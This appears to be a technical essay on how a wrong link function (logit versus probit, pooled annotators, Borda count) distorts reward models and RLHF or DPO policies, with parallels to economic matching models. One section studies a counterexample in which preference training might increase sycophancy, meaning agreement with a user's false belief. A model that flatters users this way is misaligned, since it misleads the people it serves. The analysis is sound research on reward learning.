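Unequal means don't remove the ambiguity. Suppose A beats B 84.1 per cent of the time, B beats C 84.1 per cent of the time, and A beats C 97.7 per cent of the time. If the noise has the same standard deviation for every pair, the gap in means between A and B equals the gap between B and C. But the gaps could also be 2 and 1, if the standard deviations are 2 for the pair AB, 1 for BC and 1.5 for AC. Because the three standard deviations must be able to form the sides of a triangle, the ratio of the two gaps can only be between one third and three.

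The red bus and blue bus problem, which Gerard Debreu introduced in 1960, shows how a logit model can fit every pairwise comparison and still mispredict choices among three options. Passengers compare a blue bus and two red buses from different companies, and they split evenly over each pair. A logit model fitted to these pairs gives all three buses the same score, so it predicts that each will attract a third of the passengers when all three are available, and that two thirds will therefore take a red bus. But if passengers care almost entirely about colour, only about half will.

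The table shows how the shares depend on the correlation between the two red buses' errors when all errors are normal with equal variance and the blue bus's error is independent of the others.

| Correlation between red buses | Each pair | Blue bus chosen from three | Each red bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50–50 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 50–50 | 38.5% | 30.8% |
| 0.8 | 50–50 | 42.8% | 28.6% |
| almost 1 | 50–50 | about 50% | about 25% |

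The pairwise choices are the same in every row, but the choices from three options differ. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that choices from three options identify the whole model, apart from an arbitrary unit and zero point. Their argument has three steps.

1. The win rate for each pair gives the reward gap divided by that pair's own standard deviation.
2. The frequency with which A beats both B and C gives the correlation between the two utility differences, because A wins both more often when they are more strongly correlated.
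3. These correlations determine the angles of the triangle whose sides are the standard deviations, and so the ratios of the sides. Triangles that share a side then put all the responses on one scale.

They also describe an estimator whose required sample size grows roughly with the square of the number of responses, and prove that no method can do much better. The guaranteed sample size is unrealistically large because it includes the probability of the rarest ordering of any three responses, raised to the power of −24. That probability is at most one sixth, so the factor is at least about $5 \times 10^{18}$.

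In their simulations, the models had to predict a person's choice between two options from that person's ranking of four other options. When utilities had equal means and were strongly correlated, the logit model and a probit model trained on pairs were both right about 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. A probit model trained on best-of-three choices was right 79 per cent of the time. With unequal means and the same kind of correlation, both probit models were right 95 per cent of the time, against 79 per cent for logit. Pairs therefore contain some information about correlation when the means differ.

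A more flexible link wouldn't fix the problem, because pairwise comparisons don't contain the missing information. In the bus example, logit recovers the equal mean utilities correctly, which is enough for a developer who wants one average reward. But predicting individual choices, or offering several responses that suit different people, requires the correlations.

### Annotators who want different things

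Developers usually pool comparisons from many annotators without including the annotators' identities in the reward model's input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They prove that, when all pairs are equally common, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival.

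With pooled comparisons, a response's Borda count is its average win rate against all the responses, counting a comparison with itself as one half. The result follows from the first half of the earlier argument about balanced designs. Fitted win totals equal observed ones, so a response that wins more often gets a higher score. That argument needed a common link only to show that better responses win more often.

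Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three responses. A has a utility of 10 for 60 per cent of annotators and 0 for the rest. B has a utility of 3 for 90 per cent, including everyone who likes A, and 1 for the rest. C has a utility of 2 for everyone. So 60 per cent of annotators prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer A to C, and 90 per cent prefer B to C.

| Response | Average utility | Borda count | Bradley-Terry score |
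|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| B | 2.8 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0 |

B comes first, although a majority prefers A and A's average utility is more than twice B's. Borda count uses each annotator's ranking but not the strength of their preferences, so A's lead of 7 over B counts no more than B's lead of 1 over C.

These win rates are almost the same as those in Xing's example, where all annotators shared the same values but found some differences hard to see. A developer with only pooled comparisons couldn't tell the two situations apart. The remedies differ, because better judging conditions would help in Xing's case but wouldn't make these annotators agree.

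Average utility can be impossible to recover even from unlimited comparisons. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone, while B is worth 3 to half of the annotators and −1 to the other half. B averages 1 and wins half the time. If B were instead worth 1 and −3 to the two halves, it would average −1 but still win half the time.

In this example each annotator chooses without error, but adding logistic errors doesn't solve the problem. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that pooled win rates can't reliably identify the response with the highest average utility unless each annotator's choice probability is linear in the reward gap. If 30 per cent of annotators have a gap of 4 in favour of A, 70 per cent have a gap of 1 in favour of B, and all of them follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the average gap is 0.5 in favour of A, but A wins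 only 48.3 per cent of the time. The logistic curve flattens at large gaps, so strong preferences count for less than they would in an average. A developer can't avoid this by fitting a linear link, because the curve describes how annotators choose.

It isn't obvious that a reward model should maximise average utility. Doing so would let a minority with intense preferences outweigh everyone else, and it requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda count tends to favour responses that are broadly acceptable, though critics say this rewards blandness. The larger problem is that developers often adopt Borda count without realising it.

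Borda count also depends on which responses are in the comparison set. Suppose we add to the three responses in the table two paraphrases of B that annotators consider exactly as good as B. A's Borda count rises to 0.58 and B's falls to 0.56, so A now comes first, although nobody's opinion has changed. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so this could easily happen in practice. Halpern and colleagues describe a version of the Bradley-Terry loss that gives less weight to near-duplicates, but it requires the developer to define how similar two responses are.

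They also report bounds on how much average utility is lost. Suppose all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each annotator follows a Bradley-Terry model in which a factor $\eta$ multiplies the utility gaps, so that a larger $\eta$ means less noise. In the worst case, when $\eta$ is large, the best response has at least about $\eta$ times the average utility of the response that Bradley-Terry training ranks first. This ratio grows no faster than $\eta^2$. If each annotator supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio much below $\eta/2$, so much of the worst-case loss comes from the data rather than from the Bradley-Terry fit.

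### When win rates and log-odds disagree

The four-response counterexample from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, mentioned earlier, concerns whether annotators favour responses that agree with a user's false belief. Responses a and b agree with the user, while c and d correct the belief. The language model produces a, b, c and d with probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which determine how common each pair is. The table shows the four pairs that compare an agreeing response with a correcting one.

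| Pair | Share of such comparisons | Win rate of the agreeing response | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and c | 12.5% | 41.4% | −0.35 |
| a and d | 4.2% | 12.6% | −1.94 |
| b and c | 62.5% | 35.6% | −0.59 |
| b and d | 20.8% | 98.0% | 3.89 |

The average log-odds are +0.316, which suggests that annotators favour agreement. But in the Bradley-Terry fit, agreeing responses have a mean reward 0.066 lower than correcting responses.

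The last row dominates the average log-odds, whereas the fit must match the overall win rate of the agreeing responses, only 48.4 per cent. The paper shows that, when optimisation is weak, training makes agreement more common only if the mean reward gap is positive. Here, training would make agreement slightly less common. Swapping the labels of the two groups would give the more worrying result, in which the log-odds favour correction but training increases sycophancy.

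If the fitted link is correct, the average log-odds equal the mean reward gap. The paper also proves that the gap must be positive if the average log-odds are large enough compared with the model's errors. This guarantee is useful when win rates are moderate. If they all lie between 10 and 90 per cent, and the fitted win rates are off by 2 percentage points on average, average log-odds above 0.22 guarantee a positive gap. In the counterexample, which has a 98 per cent win rate and a poor fit, the average log-odds would have to exceed about 8.8.

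A more flexible link wouldn't fix the counterexample, because the preferences are circular, with most annotators preferring b to d, d to c, and c to b. The example also has no true reward to judge the fit against, so it shows that two reasonable summaries of the same preferences can disagree, not that one of them is wrong.

### Asking each annotator more than once

When annotators differ, it helps to know which comparisons came from the same person. If annotators split 50–50 on a pair, they might all be indifferent, or half might strongly prefer each option. One comparison per annotator can't distinguish these cases. But if each annotator judged two similar pairs, indifferent annotators would give matching answers about half the time, while annotators with strong preferences would nearly always do so.

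Halpern and colleagues report that, for linear rewards and under mild further conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the whole distribution of tastes. A developer could then choose explicitly between average utility and some other way of balancing people's interests. To do this, the developer would need to record who made each comparison, information that standard reward-model training ignores.

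## How pairwise comparison differs from two-sided matching

A wrong error distribution usually does less damage to a reward model than to an estimate of marital surplus, because an annotator has only two options and developers can often use rewards without knowing their level or scale. The main exception is that, when the distribution is wrong, the recovered rewards depend on which responses developers choose to compare.

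### How the choices differ

| | Matching | Pairwise comparison | Does a wrong error distribution matter more or less in comparisons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Both partners | One annotator | Less |
| Options | Many types, or staying single | Two responses | Less |
| Scarcity | Partners are scarce and transfers adjust | Nothing is scarce | Less, for predictions |
| Level | Singles fix it | Unknown | Less, as there is no level to distort |
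| Who selects the options | The market | The developer | More |

When both sides choose, the economist has to assume an error distribution for each. Even if every error is Gumbel, men's errors may have a different spread from women's. In that case, the formula in Galichon and Salanié becomes

$$\Phi_{xy} = \tau_m\log\frac{\mu_{xy}}{\mu_{x0}} + \tau_w\log\frac{\mu_{xy}}{\mu_{0y}},$$

where $\tau_m$ and $\tau_w$ are the two spreads. The economist can set one of them to 1 as the unit of surplus but has to estimate or assume the other. Suppose $\tau_m$ is 1 and $\tau_w$ is 2. One market has four couples for every single man and one for every single woman, and a second market has the reverse. Choo and Siow's formula gives both a surplus of 1.39, but the true surplus is 1.39 in the first and 2.77 in the second. A comparison involves only one chooser, whose spread becomes the unit of reward, so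 this problem arises only if the noise varies between comparisons.

When there are more options, the choice also depends on how the errors are correlated, which the economist can get wrong. Chiappori and colleagues point out that the logit matching model has a two-sided version of the red bus and blue bus problem. In that model, the ratio $\mu_{11}\mu_{22}/(\mu_{12}\mu_{21})$ depends only on the surplus, so it can't change when people of a third type enter the market, even if they are close substitutes for one of the existing types. A comparison of two responses has no third option, so the logit assumption doesn't cause this problem there.

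Scarcity doesn't itself bias the estimated surplus, because the transfers cancel when the economist adds the men's and women's equations. It matters when the economist predicts matches in a different market. If graduates became more attractive partners, there wouldn't be enough of them for everyone who wanted one, so transfers would change until supply equalled demand again. To calculate the new matches, the economist has to use the assumed error distribution a second time.

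*Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (Christensen and Connault, 2019) describes this as a general problem with predicting the effects of a policy. Researchers use the assumed distribution first to estimate the model and then to solve it under the new policy, often for tail events that the data don't cover. Suppose that a subsidy raises the marriage rate from 50 to 70 per cent in a market with one type on each side and equal numbers of men and women. Doubling the subsidy would leave 15.5 per cent single under logit errors and 14.7 per cent under normal errors. Quadrupling it would leave 3.3 and 1.8 per cent single, respectively. The predictions are similar near the observed data but differ by almost a factor of two further away.

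KL-regularised training uses the estimated rewards directly, without this second step of converting them back into choice probabilities. The assumed distribution therefore affects the policy only through those rewards.

Comparisons identify only differences in reward, much as marriage data without singles leave the level of the surplus unknown. A wrong link function therefore can't distort the level of reward, but a developer also can't learn from comparisons whether the best response to a prompt is any good.

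The reassuring result about complementarity also doesn't carry over, because comparisons have no equivalent of staying single. That result depended on an omitted error that made every kind of couple more common and singles less common.

A wrong link does more harm when the developer chooses the pairs, because the fitted rewards then depend on which responses the developer samples, as *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also proves. A developer who collects new comparisons after each round of training may therefore recover different rewards even if the annotators' preferences haven't changed. An economist who estimates a separate surplus for every pair of types doesn't face this problem in a single market, because some set of surpluses always fits the matching table perfectly. But for the same reason, the economist can't detect a wrong error distribution from a single market, whereas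 comparisons among three or more responses can reveal one.

### What economists need from the surplus

Economists often need the level of the surplus. Choo and Siow, for example, used their model to estimate how the 1973 liberalisation of abortion in the United States affected marriage. Economists who study educational sorting need complementarities instead, and those who study policy need predictions about markets that don't yet exist.

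Another common quantity is the marital college premium, the increase in a person's expected payoff in the marriage market from having a degree. With logit errors, a type's expected payoff is minus the logarithm of the share of that type who stay single. If 20 per cent of men without degrees and 10 per cent of men with degrees stay single, the premium is $\log 2$, or 0.69. Normal errors with the same variance give 0.68 when the only choice is between marriage and single life. But if the shares are 10 and 1 per cent, the premium is 2.30 with logit errors and 1.82 with normal ones. As with the subsidy, the assumed distribution matters most when few people stay single.

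The 2017 study by Chiappori, Salanié and Weiss found that this premium had risen in the United States, especially for women. Gualdani and Sinha dropped the logit assumption and found no evidence of a rise in the same data, though their estimates were particularly uninformative about women. They also relaxed other assumptions, as they did for their results on sorting, so logit may not be the only reason for the difference.

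Economists can't cancel an error in the scale of the surplus by adjusting a parameter like the KL weight $\beta$. They can avoid the problem only by asking questions that don't depend on scale, such as whether a complementarity is positive.

### What developers need from the rewards

Best-of-N sampling depends only on how the reward ranks the responses to each prompt. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) studies preference pairs in which the chosen response is the best of $N$ samples and, in the simplest version, the rejected response is a separate random sample. The learned reward badly distorts the reward gaps between responses, but the paper proves that it ranks them in the same order as the true reward.

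Suppose the model produces three responses equally often, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and $N$ is 2. The best of two samples is the worst response one time in nine, the middle one three times in nine and the top one five times in nine. The learned reward is the logarithm of how much more common a response is among the chosen samples than among the rejected ones, so the gap in learned reward is 1.10 between the worst and middle responses and 0.51 between the middle and top ones. Neither gap would change if the top response had a true reward of 30 instead of 3. A developer could safely use these scores to pick the best response, but not to decide how strongly training should favour it.

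KL-regularised training needs the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards. The optimal policy depends on the rewards only through their ratio to $\beta$, so if a distortion multiplies all the rewards by the same factor, a developer can correct for it by changing $\beta$. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that picks among $n$ samples at random but favours those with higher scores. It divides the rewards by a parameter $\lambda$, so changing $\lambda$ can correct for the same distortion.

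This describes the optimal policy, which real training may not reach. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that the reward model with the most accurate ranking wasn't always the best one for training. Low reward variance could slow training even when the ranking was accurate. Reward scale also has some effect on training, because multiplying the rewards and $\beta$ by the same constant makes each update larger, much like raising the learning rate.

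### Kallus's bound on the policy error

Kallus makes the point about scale precise for a developer who chooses $\beta$ to meet a fixed KL budget. Let $r^*$ be the true reward, $\hat r$ the estimated one and $\beta^*$ the weight at which training on the true reward would use exactly the budget. He measures the error in the estimated reward as

$$\rho(\hat r) = \min_{a>0,\;b(x)}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(a\,\hat r(x,y) - b(x) - \frac{r^*(x,y)}{\beta^*}\right)^2}.$$

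The constant $a$ rescales the rewards for all prompts together, while $b(x)$ shifts those for each prompt separately. What remains is the typical error that no common rescaling or shift can remove, averaged over the responses that the reference model produces. Kallus's theorem says that the trained policy $\hat\pi$ and the optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\text{TV}(\hat\pi, \pi^*) \leq C\,\rho(\hat r)$$

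for some constant $C$. The left-hand side is the average total variation distance, or the share of probability that the trained policy puts on the wrong responses. If a wrong link causes only a scale distortion, $\rho$ is zero and the policy is exactly right.

The theorem assumes that the rewards are bounded, that the reference model gives every response it can produce at least some minimum probability, and that the policy can represent the optimum. The budget must also be small enough that the policy can't always pick the highest-scoring response. With three equally likely responses, the budget must be below $\log 3$, or about 1.10.

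The proof first fixes $\beta$ and shows that a small change in the rewards causes only a small change in the policy. A later step, about the choice of $\beta$, uses an inequality in the wrong direction, so the explicit constant in the proof isn't reliable. But the bound still holds with a different constant. After the best rescaling and shift, the estimated rewards are close to the true ones, so with $\beta$ fixed they produce a policy whose KL divergence is close to the budget. The developer then needs only a small change in $\beta$ to meet the budget exactly, and this changes the policy only slightly more.

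The constant may be very large for a language model. The proof's bound weakens as training makes some responses many times more likely than under the reference model. The theorem is therefore better evidence about which kinds of error matter than about how large the policy error will be.

### The policy for three responses

The earlier example with responses L, M and H shows how much of the error rescaling can correct. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and the reference model produces each response equally often. When the true link is probit and annotators compare all three pairs equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit gives gaps of 1.69 and 3.88 instead of 1 and 2, so the scores are 0, 1.69 and 5.57.

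| Rewards | $\beta$ | L | M | H | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 4.2% | 11.4% | 84.4% | 0.57 |
| Distorted | 1 | 0.4% | 2.0% | 97.6% | 0.98 |
| Distorted | 1.9 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 84.5% | 0.57 |

At the same $\beta$, the distorted rewards put 13 percentage points too much probability on H. The resulting policy has a higher average true reward than the optimal one, 2.95 against 2.65, because it moves further from the reference model. But its KL divergence from that model is about 70 per cent larger than intended. The developer wanted the policy to stay closer to the reference model, for instance to preserve its fluency, and the inflated rewards outweigh the penalty meant to keep it there.

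Raising $\beta$ to 1.9 brings the KL divergence back to 0.57 and leaves less than half a percentage point of probability in the wrong place. This works because multiplying the distorted scores by 0.535 and adding 0.04 gives 0.04, 0.94 and 3.02, which are close to the true rewards. By Kallus's measure, the typical error $\rho$ is then 0.04, compared with 1.09 if the developer removes the shift but not the scale.

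Rescaling to the same KL divergence works nearly as well for the other comparison designs in the earlier example, even though their ratios between the two gaps ranged from 1.3 to 3.0. After rescaling, the probability of each response is within 2 percentage points of the correct one under every design. Shape distortions that look serious in the rewards can therefore have little effect on the policy, at least when there are only a few responses and the rewards rank them correctly.

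A developer can find the right $\beta$ by measuring the KL divergence on a separate set of prompts. Kallus shows that the resulting policy error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of prompts. This step needs no new human labels. It also needs no retraining, because the developer can approximate the policy for a different $\beta$ by mixing the next-token scores of the trained and reference models.

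### When rescaling fails

One value of $\beta$ can't correct different scale distortions on different prompts. In the earlier example, the two prompts have noise scales of 0.5 and 2, and the optimal policy gives the better response 88 per cent of the time on both. Matching the average KL divergence raises $\beta$ only from 0.5 to 0.56, and the resulting policy gives the better response 97 per cent of the time on the first prompt and 71 per cent on the second.

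Setting a separate budget for each prompt would restore the correct policy in this example. But it would also make the policy move equally far from the reference model on every prompt, including those where the choice of response hardly matters.

Remaining errors matter more under strong optimisation. Overrating one response by 0.2 relative to another multiplies the odds of producing it by 1.2 when $\beta$ is 1, but by 7.4 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Rare responses are especially dangerous because they have little weight under $\rho$. Suppose all responses are equally good, but the reward model overrates one by 8, and the reference model produces that response 0.1 per cent of the time. The typical error is only 0.25. The trained policy would produce the overrated response less than 1 per cent of the time with a $\beta$ of 4, but 75 per cent of the time with a $\beta$ of 1.

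Best-of-N sampling has a similar weakness when $N$ is large. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that the outcome depends on whether correct or incorrect responses are more common among the highest scores. Suppose a model gives correct and incorrect answers equally often. Scores for correct answers are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and scores for incorrect answers are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Correct answers score higher on average, but incorrect answers are just as common among scores above 2 and 17 times as common among scores above 4. Taking more samples therefore eventually makes the selected answer more likely to be wrong.

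A wrong link that preserves the order of the responses can't cause this failure. As $\beta$ falls towards zero, any rewards that rank the responses correctly lead to the same policy, which always gives the best response. The danger comes from ranking mistakes near the top, which no positive rescaling can correct.

In the earlier chain of comparisons, a sparse design gave response A, with a true reward of 1.9, a higher score than response B, with a true reward of 2.0. If the reference model produces the four responses in that example equally often, the policy produces A 42 per cent of the time and B 38 per cent with a KL budget of 0.2, and A 88 per cent and B 12 per cent with a budget of 1.0. The correct policy would swap the percentages for A and B in each case. Little reward is lost here because the two responses are almost equally good. But in the longer chain, a response could outrank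 one that was better by almost a full unit of reward, and strong optimisation would then lose nearly all of that difference.

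## Experiments that plant a non-logistic link

The theory shows how a wrong link distorts rewards, but not how much it harms a policy trained on a realistic number of comparisons. Experimenters can measure that harm by choosing the true rewards and link. They generate artificial preferences from these, train as if the link were logistic, and score the resulting policy with the true rewards.

Kallus's experiments most closely resemble the matching simulations. He compared direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a Bradley-Terry reward implicitly, with three methods that do not assume a link. DPO did worse as the planted link moved away from the logistic curve, while at least one of the other methods still performed well in each test. Other experiments found little harm, mostly because they planted links closer to the logistic curve or because their labels followed a logistic link.

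### A mixture of two shifted logistic curves

In Kallus's first test, the probability that an annotator prefers a response with a true lead of $d$ is

$$F(d) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\big(4(d-s)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\big(4(d+s)\big).$$

The shift $s$ controls the misspecification. At $s = 0$ the link is logistic, and the factor of 4 only sets the noise level. The link with a nonzero $s$ would arise if, in each comparison, annotators gave an undeserved bonus of $s$ to one response at random, perhaps because it came first on the screen.

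| Shift | Win rate at a true gap of 1 | Win rate at a true gap of 2 | Bradley-Terry gap for the second pair, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.2% | 99.97% | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 93.9% | 99.9% | 2.4 |
| 1 | 75.0% | 99.1% | 4.3 |
| 1.5 | 56.0% | 94.0% | 11.5 |

The last column should be 2 in every row. At the largest shift, annotators hardly notice a gap of 1 but usually notice a gap of 2, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to many comparisons of each pair would estimate the second gap to be more than eleven times the first. This distorts the shape far more than probit errors do.

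A larger shift also makes the labels noisier, which would hurt any method, so a fall in DPO's performance does not by itself show that the wrong link is the cause. Comparing DPO with methods trained on the same labels is more informative, because the label noise is the same for all of them.

### Three methods that do not assume a link

Like DPO, Kallus's three methods start from the reward that a policy implies. DPO uses the logistic curve to convert the gap in implied reward between two responses into a win rate. Kallus's methods either estimate from the data how win rates rise with the gap or avoid using win rates.

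**The profiling method** (PSPO) alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the policy fixed, sort the comparisons by implied gap, and find the increasing curve that best explains the choices.
2. Hold the curve fixed, and adjust the policy to make the observed choices more likely.

Suppose five comparisons are sorted from the lowest implied gap to the highest, and the first-listed response lost, won, lost, won and won. An increasing curve can't fall, so the fit pools the second and third comparisons, giving win rates of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Kallus proves that the method finds the right policy with enough data, but doesn't establish how quickly. The fitted curve changes abruptly as the policy changes, which makes training difficult.

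**The plug-in method** (OSPO) estimates the win rate at each implied gap by averaging the outcomes of other comparisons with similar gaps. It uses this smooth estimate as the link and adjusts the policy to raise the likelihood.

The method's main advantage is that errors in the estimated link affect the final policy only through their square. With 1,000 comparisons, a typical error in the link might be of the order of $1000^{-1/3} = 0.1$, which squares to 0.01. Ordinary sampling error is larger, of the order of $1000^{-1/2} \approx 0.03$. These figures leave out constants, but they show why a rough estimate of the link can be good enough. In large samples, the method does about as well as if the developer had known the link.

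Because the smooth curve doesn't have to increase, a policy that reverses every preference can fit as well as the right one. After training, the developer therefore checks whether larger implied reward gaps go with more wins, and reverses the implied reward if they don't.

**The ranking method** (RSPO) fits rewards by ranking comparisons against each other, so it needs no estimate of the link. If all comparisons share the same link, the first-listed response is more likely to win when the true reward gap in its favor is larger. RSPO therefore chooses rewards so that this gap tends to be larger in comparisons the first-listed response won than in those it lost. This uses more information than Manski's maximum-score estimator, which uses only whether each gap is positive.

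A count of correctly ordered pairs is hard to optimise, because it jumps whenever two gaps change places. In practice, Kallus replaces it with a smooth loss. Let $g_i$ be the implied lead of the preferred response in comparison $i$. For each two comparisons in a batch, the loss is

$$\log\left(1+e^{-(g_i+g_j)}\right).$$

The method adds the two leads because it trains $g_i$ to exceed $-g_j$, the gap in comparison $j$ when the losing response is listed first. This is the same as making $g_i + g_j$ positive. A developer can implement the method with a small change to DPO. However, the smooth loss has the same logistic form as DPO's, so the practical version still depends partly on the logistic link.

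For simple policy classes, the error bounds for the plug-in and ranking methods both shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. For one more complex class that Kallus considers, halving the bound takes about 16 times as much data with the plug-in method and about 4,000 times as much with the ranking method. The bounds are upper limits on the error, so the ranking method could do much better in practice.

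### What happened to DPO

In the synthetic test, each prompt was a list of 20 random numbers with ten possible responses, and a randomly chosen neural network determined the true rewards. Each method learned from 1,000 comparisons, and Kallus ran the test 1,000 times at seven shifts from 0 to 1.5. He then adjusted every policy to a KL budget of 0.2 and measured its average true reward.

In the language-model test, a lightly fine-tuned version of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, wrote two responses to each of 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. A Skywork reward model scored the responses, and Kallus treated these scores as the true rewards. He rescaled the score gaps to a standard deviation of 1, generated preferences from the mixture, and measured the trained policies at a KL budget of 0.5. He repeated this test only four times.

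| Method | Synthetic test | Language-model test |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Fell as the shift grew | Fell as the shift grew |
| Profiling | Weaker than the others at first, but roughly flat | Held up, with noisy results |
| Plug-in | Best at every shift | Held up, with noisy results |
| Ranking | Some robustness at small shifts, then fell | Held up |

All four methods did well when the link was logistic. Scale distortion can't explain DPO's decline, because every policy had the same KL budget. The wrong link also wouldn't have caused ranking errors in a flexible enough model with unlimited data, because the synthetic test drew the two responses in each comparison independently from the reference policy. The remaining possible causes are errors in the relative sizes of the reward gaps and errors from learning with limited data.

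The plug-in method's success suggests that the labels still contained enough information and that DPO used it poorly. The plug-in method was also the best at zero shift, where DPO has the right link, so some of its advantage must come from something else, such as the way it smooths noisy data. The harm from a wrong link is therefore better measured by how much further DPO falls behind as the shift grows.

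The language-model results are harder to interpret. The ranking method's performance fell in the synthetic test but not here, and with four repetitions we can't tell whether that difference is real. Kallus regards the method as a good compromise because it is simple and trained more steadily than the other two. The profiling and plug-in methods also mixed 5 per cent of a logistic curve into their estimated links to keep training stable.

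It is also unclear how strong the misspecification was. The main text says both tests used the same mixture, but the appendix gives the language-model version without the factor of 4. If the score gaps are roughly normal, a shift of 1.5 would reduce the share of correct labels from 87 to 59 per cent with the factor, but only from 67 to 62 per cent without it. The Bradley-Terry gap for a true gap of 2 would be 11.5 times that for a true gap of 1 with the factor, and 2.2 times without it. DPO's decline would be more worrying if the factor was left out, because a much smaller departure from the logistic curve would have caused it.

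### Lasting bias or slower learning?

Galichon and colleagues kept doubling the size of their simulated marriage market until the error stopped falling, which showed that the remaining error was bias. Kallus used only one dataset size in each test, so his results show that a wrong link can hurt DPO at that size, but not how much of the harm would disappear with more comparisons.

A small calculation suggests that the lasting part could be modest. It uses the three responses from earlier, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and assumes that the reference model produces them equally often. At a shift of 1.5, with unlimited comparisons of every pair, the Bradley-Terry scores are 0, 0.34 and 3.64. The second gap is almost ten times the first when it should be only twice as large, which is a severe distortion. Yet with a KL budget of 0.2, the resulting policy gets 98 per cent of the possible increase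 in true reward.

The loss is larger when gap sizes vary across prompts. Suppose each prompt has two equally likely responses, whose true rewards differ by 1 on half of the prompts and by 2 on the rest. The recovered gaps are 0.24 and 2.76, so training uses nearly all of the KL budget on the second group. The policy then gets 92 per cent of the possible increase in true reward, and greater variation between prompts would reduce this share further.

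In a finite dataset, a wrong link can also waste information. At a shift of 1.5, comparisons with a small gap are nearly random, while those with a large gap are quite informative. A method that uses the link's true shape can give the large-gap comparisons more weight. DPO can't, and with 1,000 comparisons this may have caused much of its decline. Rerunning the test with 10,000 and 100,000 comparisons would show whether it did.

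### Milder links do less damage

Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025), in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, found much less sensitivity to the error distribution. They wanted to recover an expert's beliefs about which values of a quantity are likely. A simulated expert chose whichever of two points seemed more probable, with the log probability density as the reward. The researchers always fitted a Bradley-Terry model, but drew the expert's errors from exponential, Gumbel or normal distributions.

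The experiments used three two-dimensional test shapes, with about 2,000 comparisons per shape and ten repetitions of each setting. The table shows the settings in which all the errors have a standard deviation of 1, so that only the shape of the error distribution differs. The numbers are Wasserstein distances, which measure how far probability must move to turn the estimated density into the true one, so lower is better.

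| Test shape | Exponential errors | Gumbel errors (correct model) | Normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crescent | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Two crescents | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Ring | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

The correct model gave the best result for only one shape, and most differences were no larger than the variation between repetitions. Other sources of error evidently mattered more than the link. Mikkola and colleagues describe their results as relatively robust, and this comparison supports that description.

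The result is compatible with DPO's decline because these links are much closer to logistic. The Bradley-Terry gap for a true gap of 2 would be 1.8 times that for a true gap of 1 with exponential errors, 2.1 times with normal errors, and 11.5 times with Kallus's largest shift. The density study provides some reassurance about choosing logit over probit, but little about annotators who ignore small differences or often choose at random.

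The experimenters chose the links in both studies, so a developer cannot learn from either one which link human annotators follow. The robust result for normal errors and the poor result for a large shift can both be right.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) study theoretically how errors in a model of human behaviour affect the inferred reward. In the worst case, a small, carefully constructed bias in behaviour can cause an arbitrarily large error in the reward. Under assumptions that they consider reasonable, however, the reward error is at most proportional to the error in the human model. They support both results with control tasks that use simulated and human data.

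In pairwise comparisons with win rates between 10 and 90 per cent, an error of one percentage point changes the Bradley-Terry gap by at most about 0.1. But moving a win rate from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds 2.3 to the gap, and the gap grows without limit as the win rate approaches 100 per cent. Developers can therefore reduce the effect of a wrong link by comparing responses of similar quality, although they then depend more on chains of comparisons to estimate large gaps.

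*Human irrationality* (2021) is less reassuring. It simulated people with various systematic biases. The inferred rewards were much worse when the learner assumed a "Boltzmann-rational" person, who chooses among courses of action with logit probabilities, than when it was given the type of bias. The harm from this wrong assumption was much greater than the differences between the biases.

One simulated person was short-sighted and headed for a nearby reward at the bottom of a grid because they could not see another one at the top. The Boltzmann model could explain this choice only if the bottom reward was not much smaller than the top one. The model is wrong about which consequences the person considers, and a different error distribution wouldn't correct that. The experiment is therefore evidence that wrong models of people can do serious harm, but not that the logistic curve is the cause.

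### When a simpler classifier beats Bradley-Terry

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* compares explicit Bradley-Terry reward models with a cruder alternative, a classifier that predicts from each response alone whether it won its comparison. The predicted log-odds of winning serve as the reward. Because the classifier doesn't use the other response, developers can build it with standard tools such as decision trees.

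With enough data and randomly chosen opponents, this approach should rank the responses to a prompt correctly under any common link, as a flexible Bradley-Terry model does. The size of the score is less meaningful because it depends on the quality of the opponents.

The experiments covered more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two datasets about helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers treated scores from existing reward models as the true rewards and generated noisy labels from them. They tested each trained model by using it to choose the best of 500 responses. The classifiers usually did better than the Bradley-Terry models, and their performance fell less as labels became noisier, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong.

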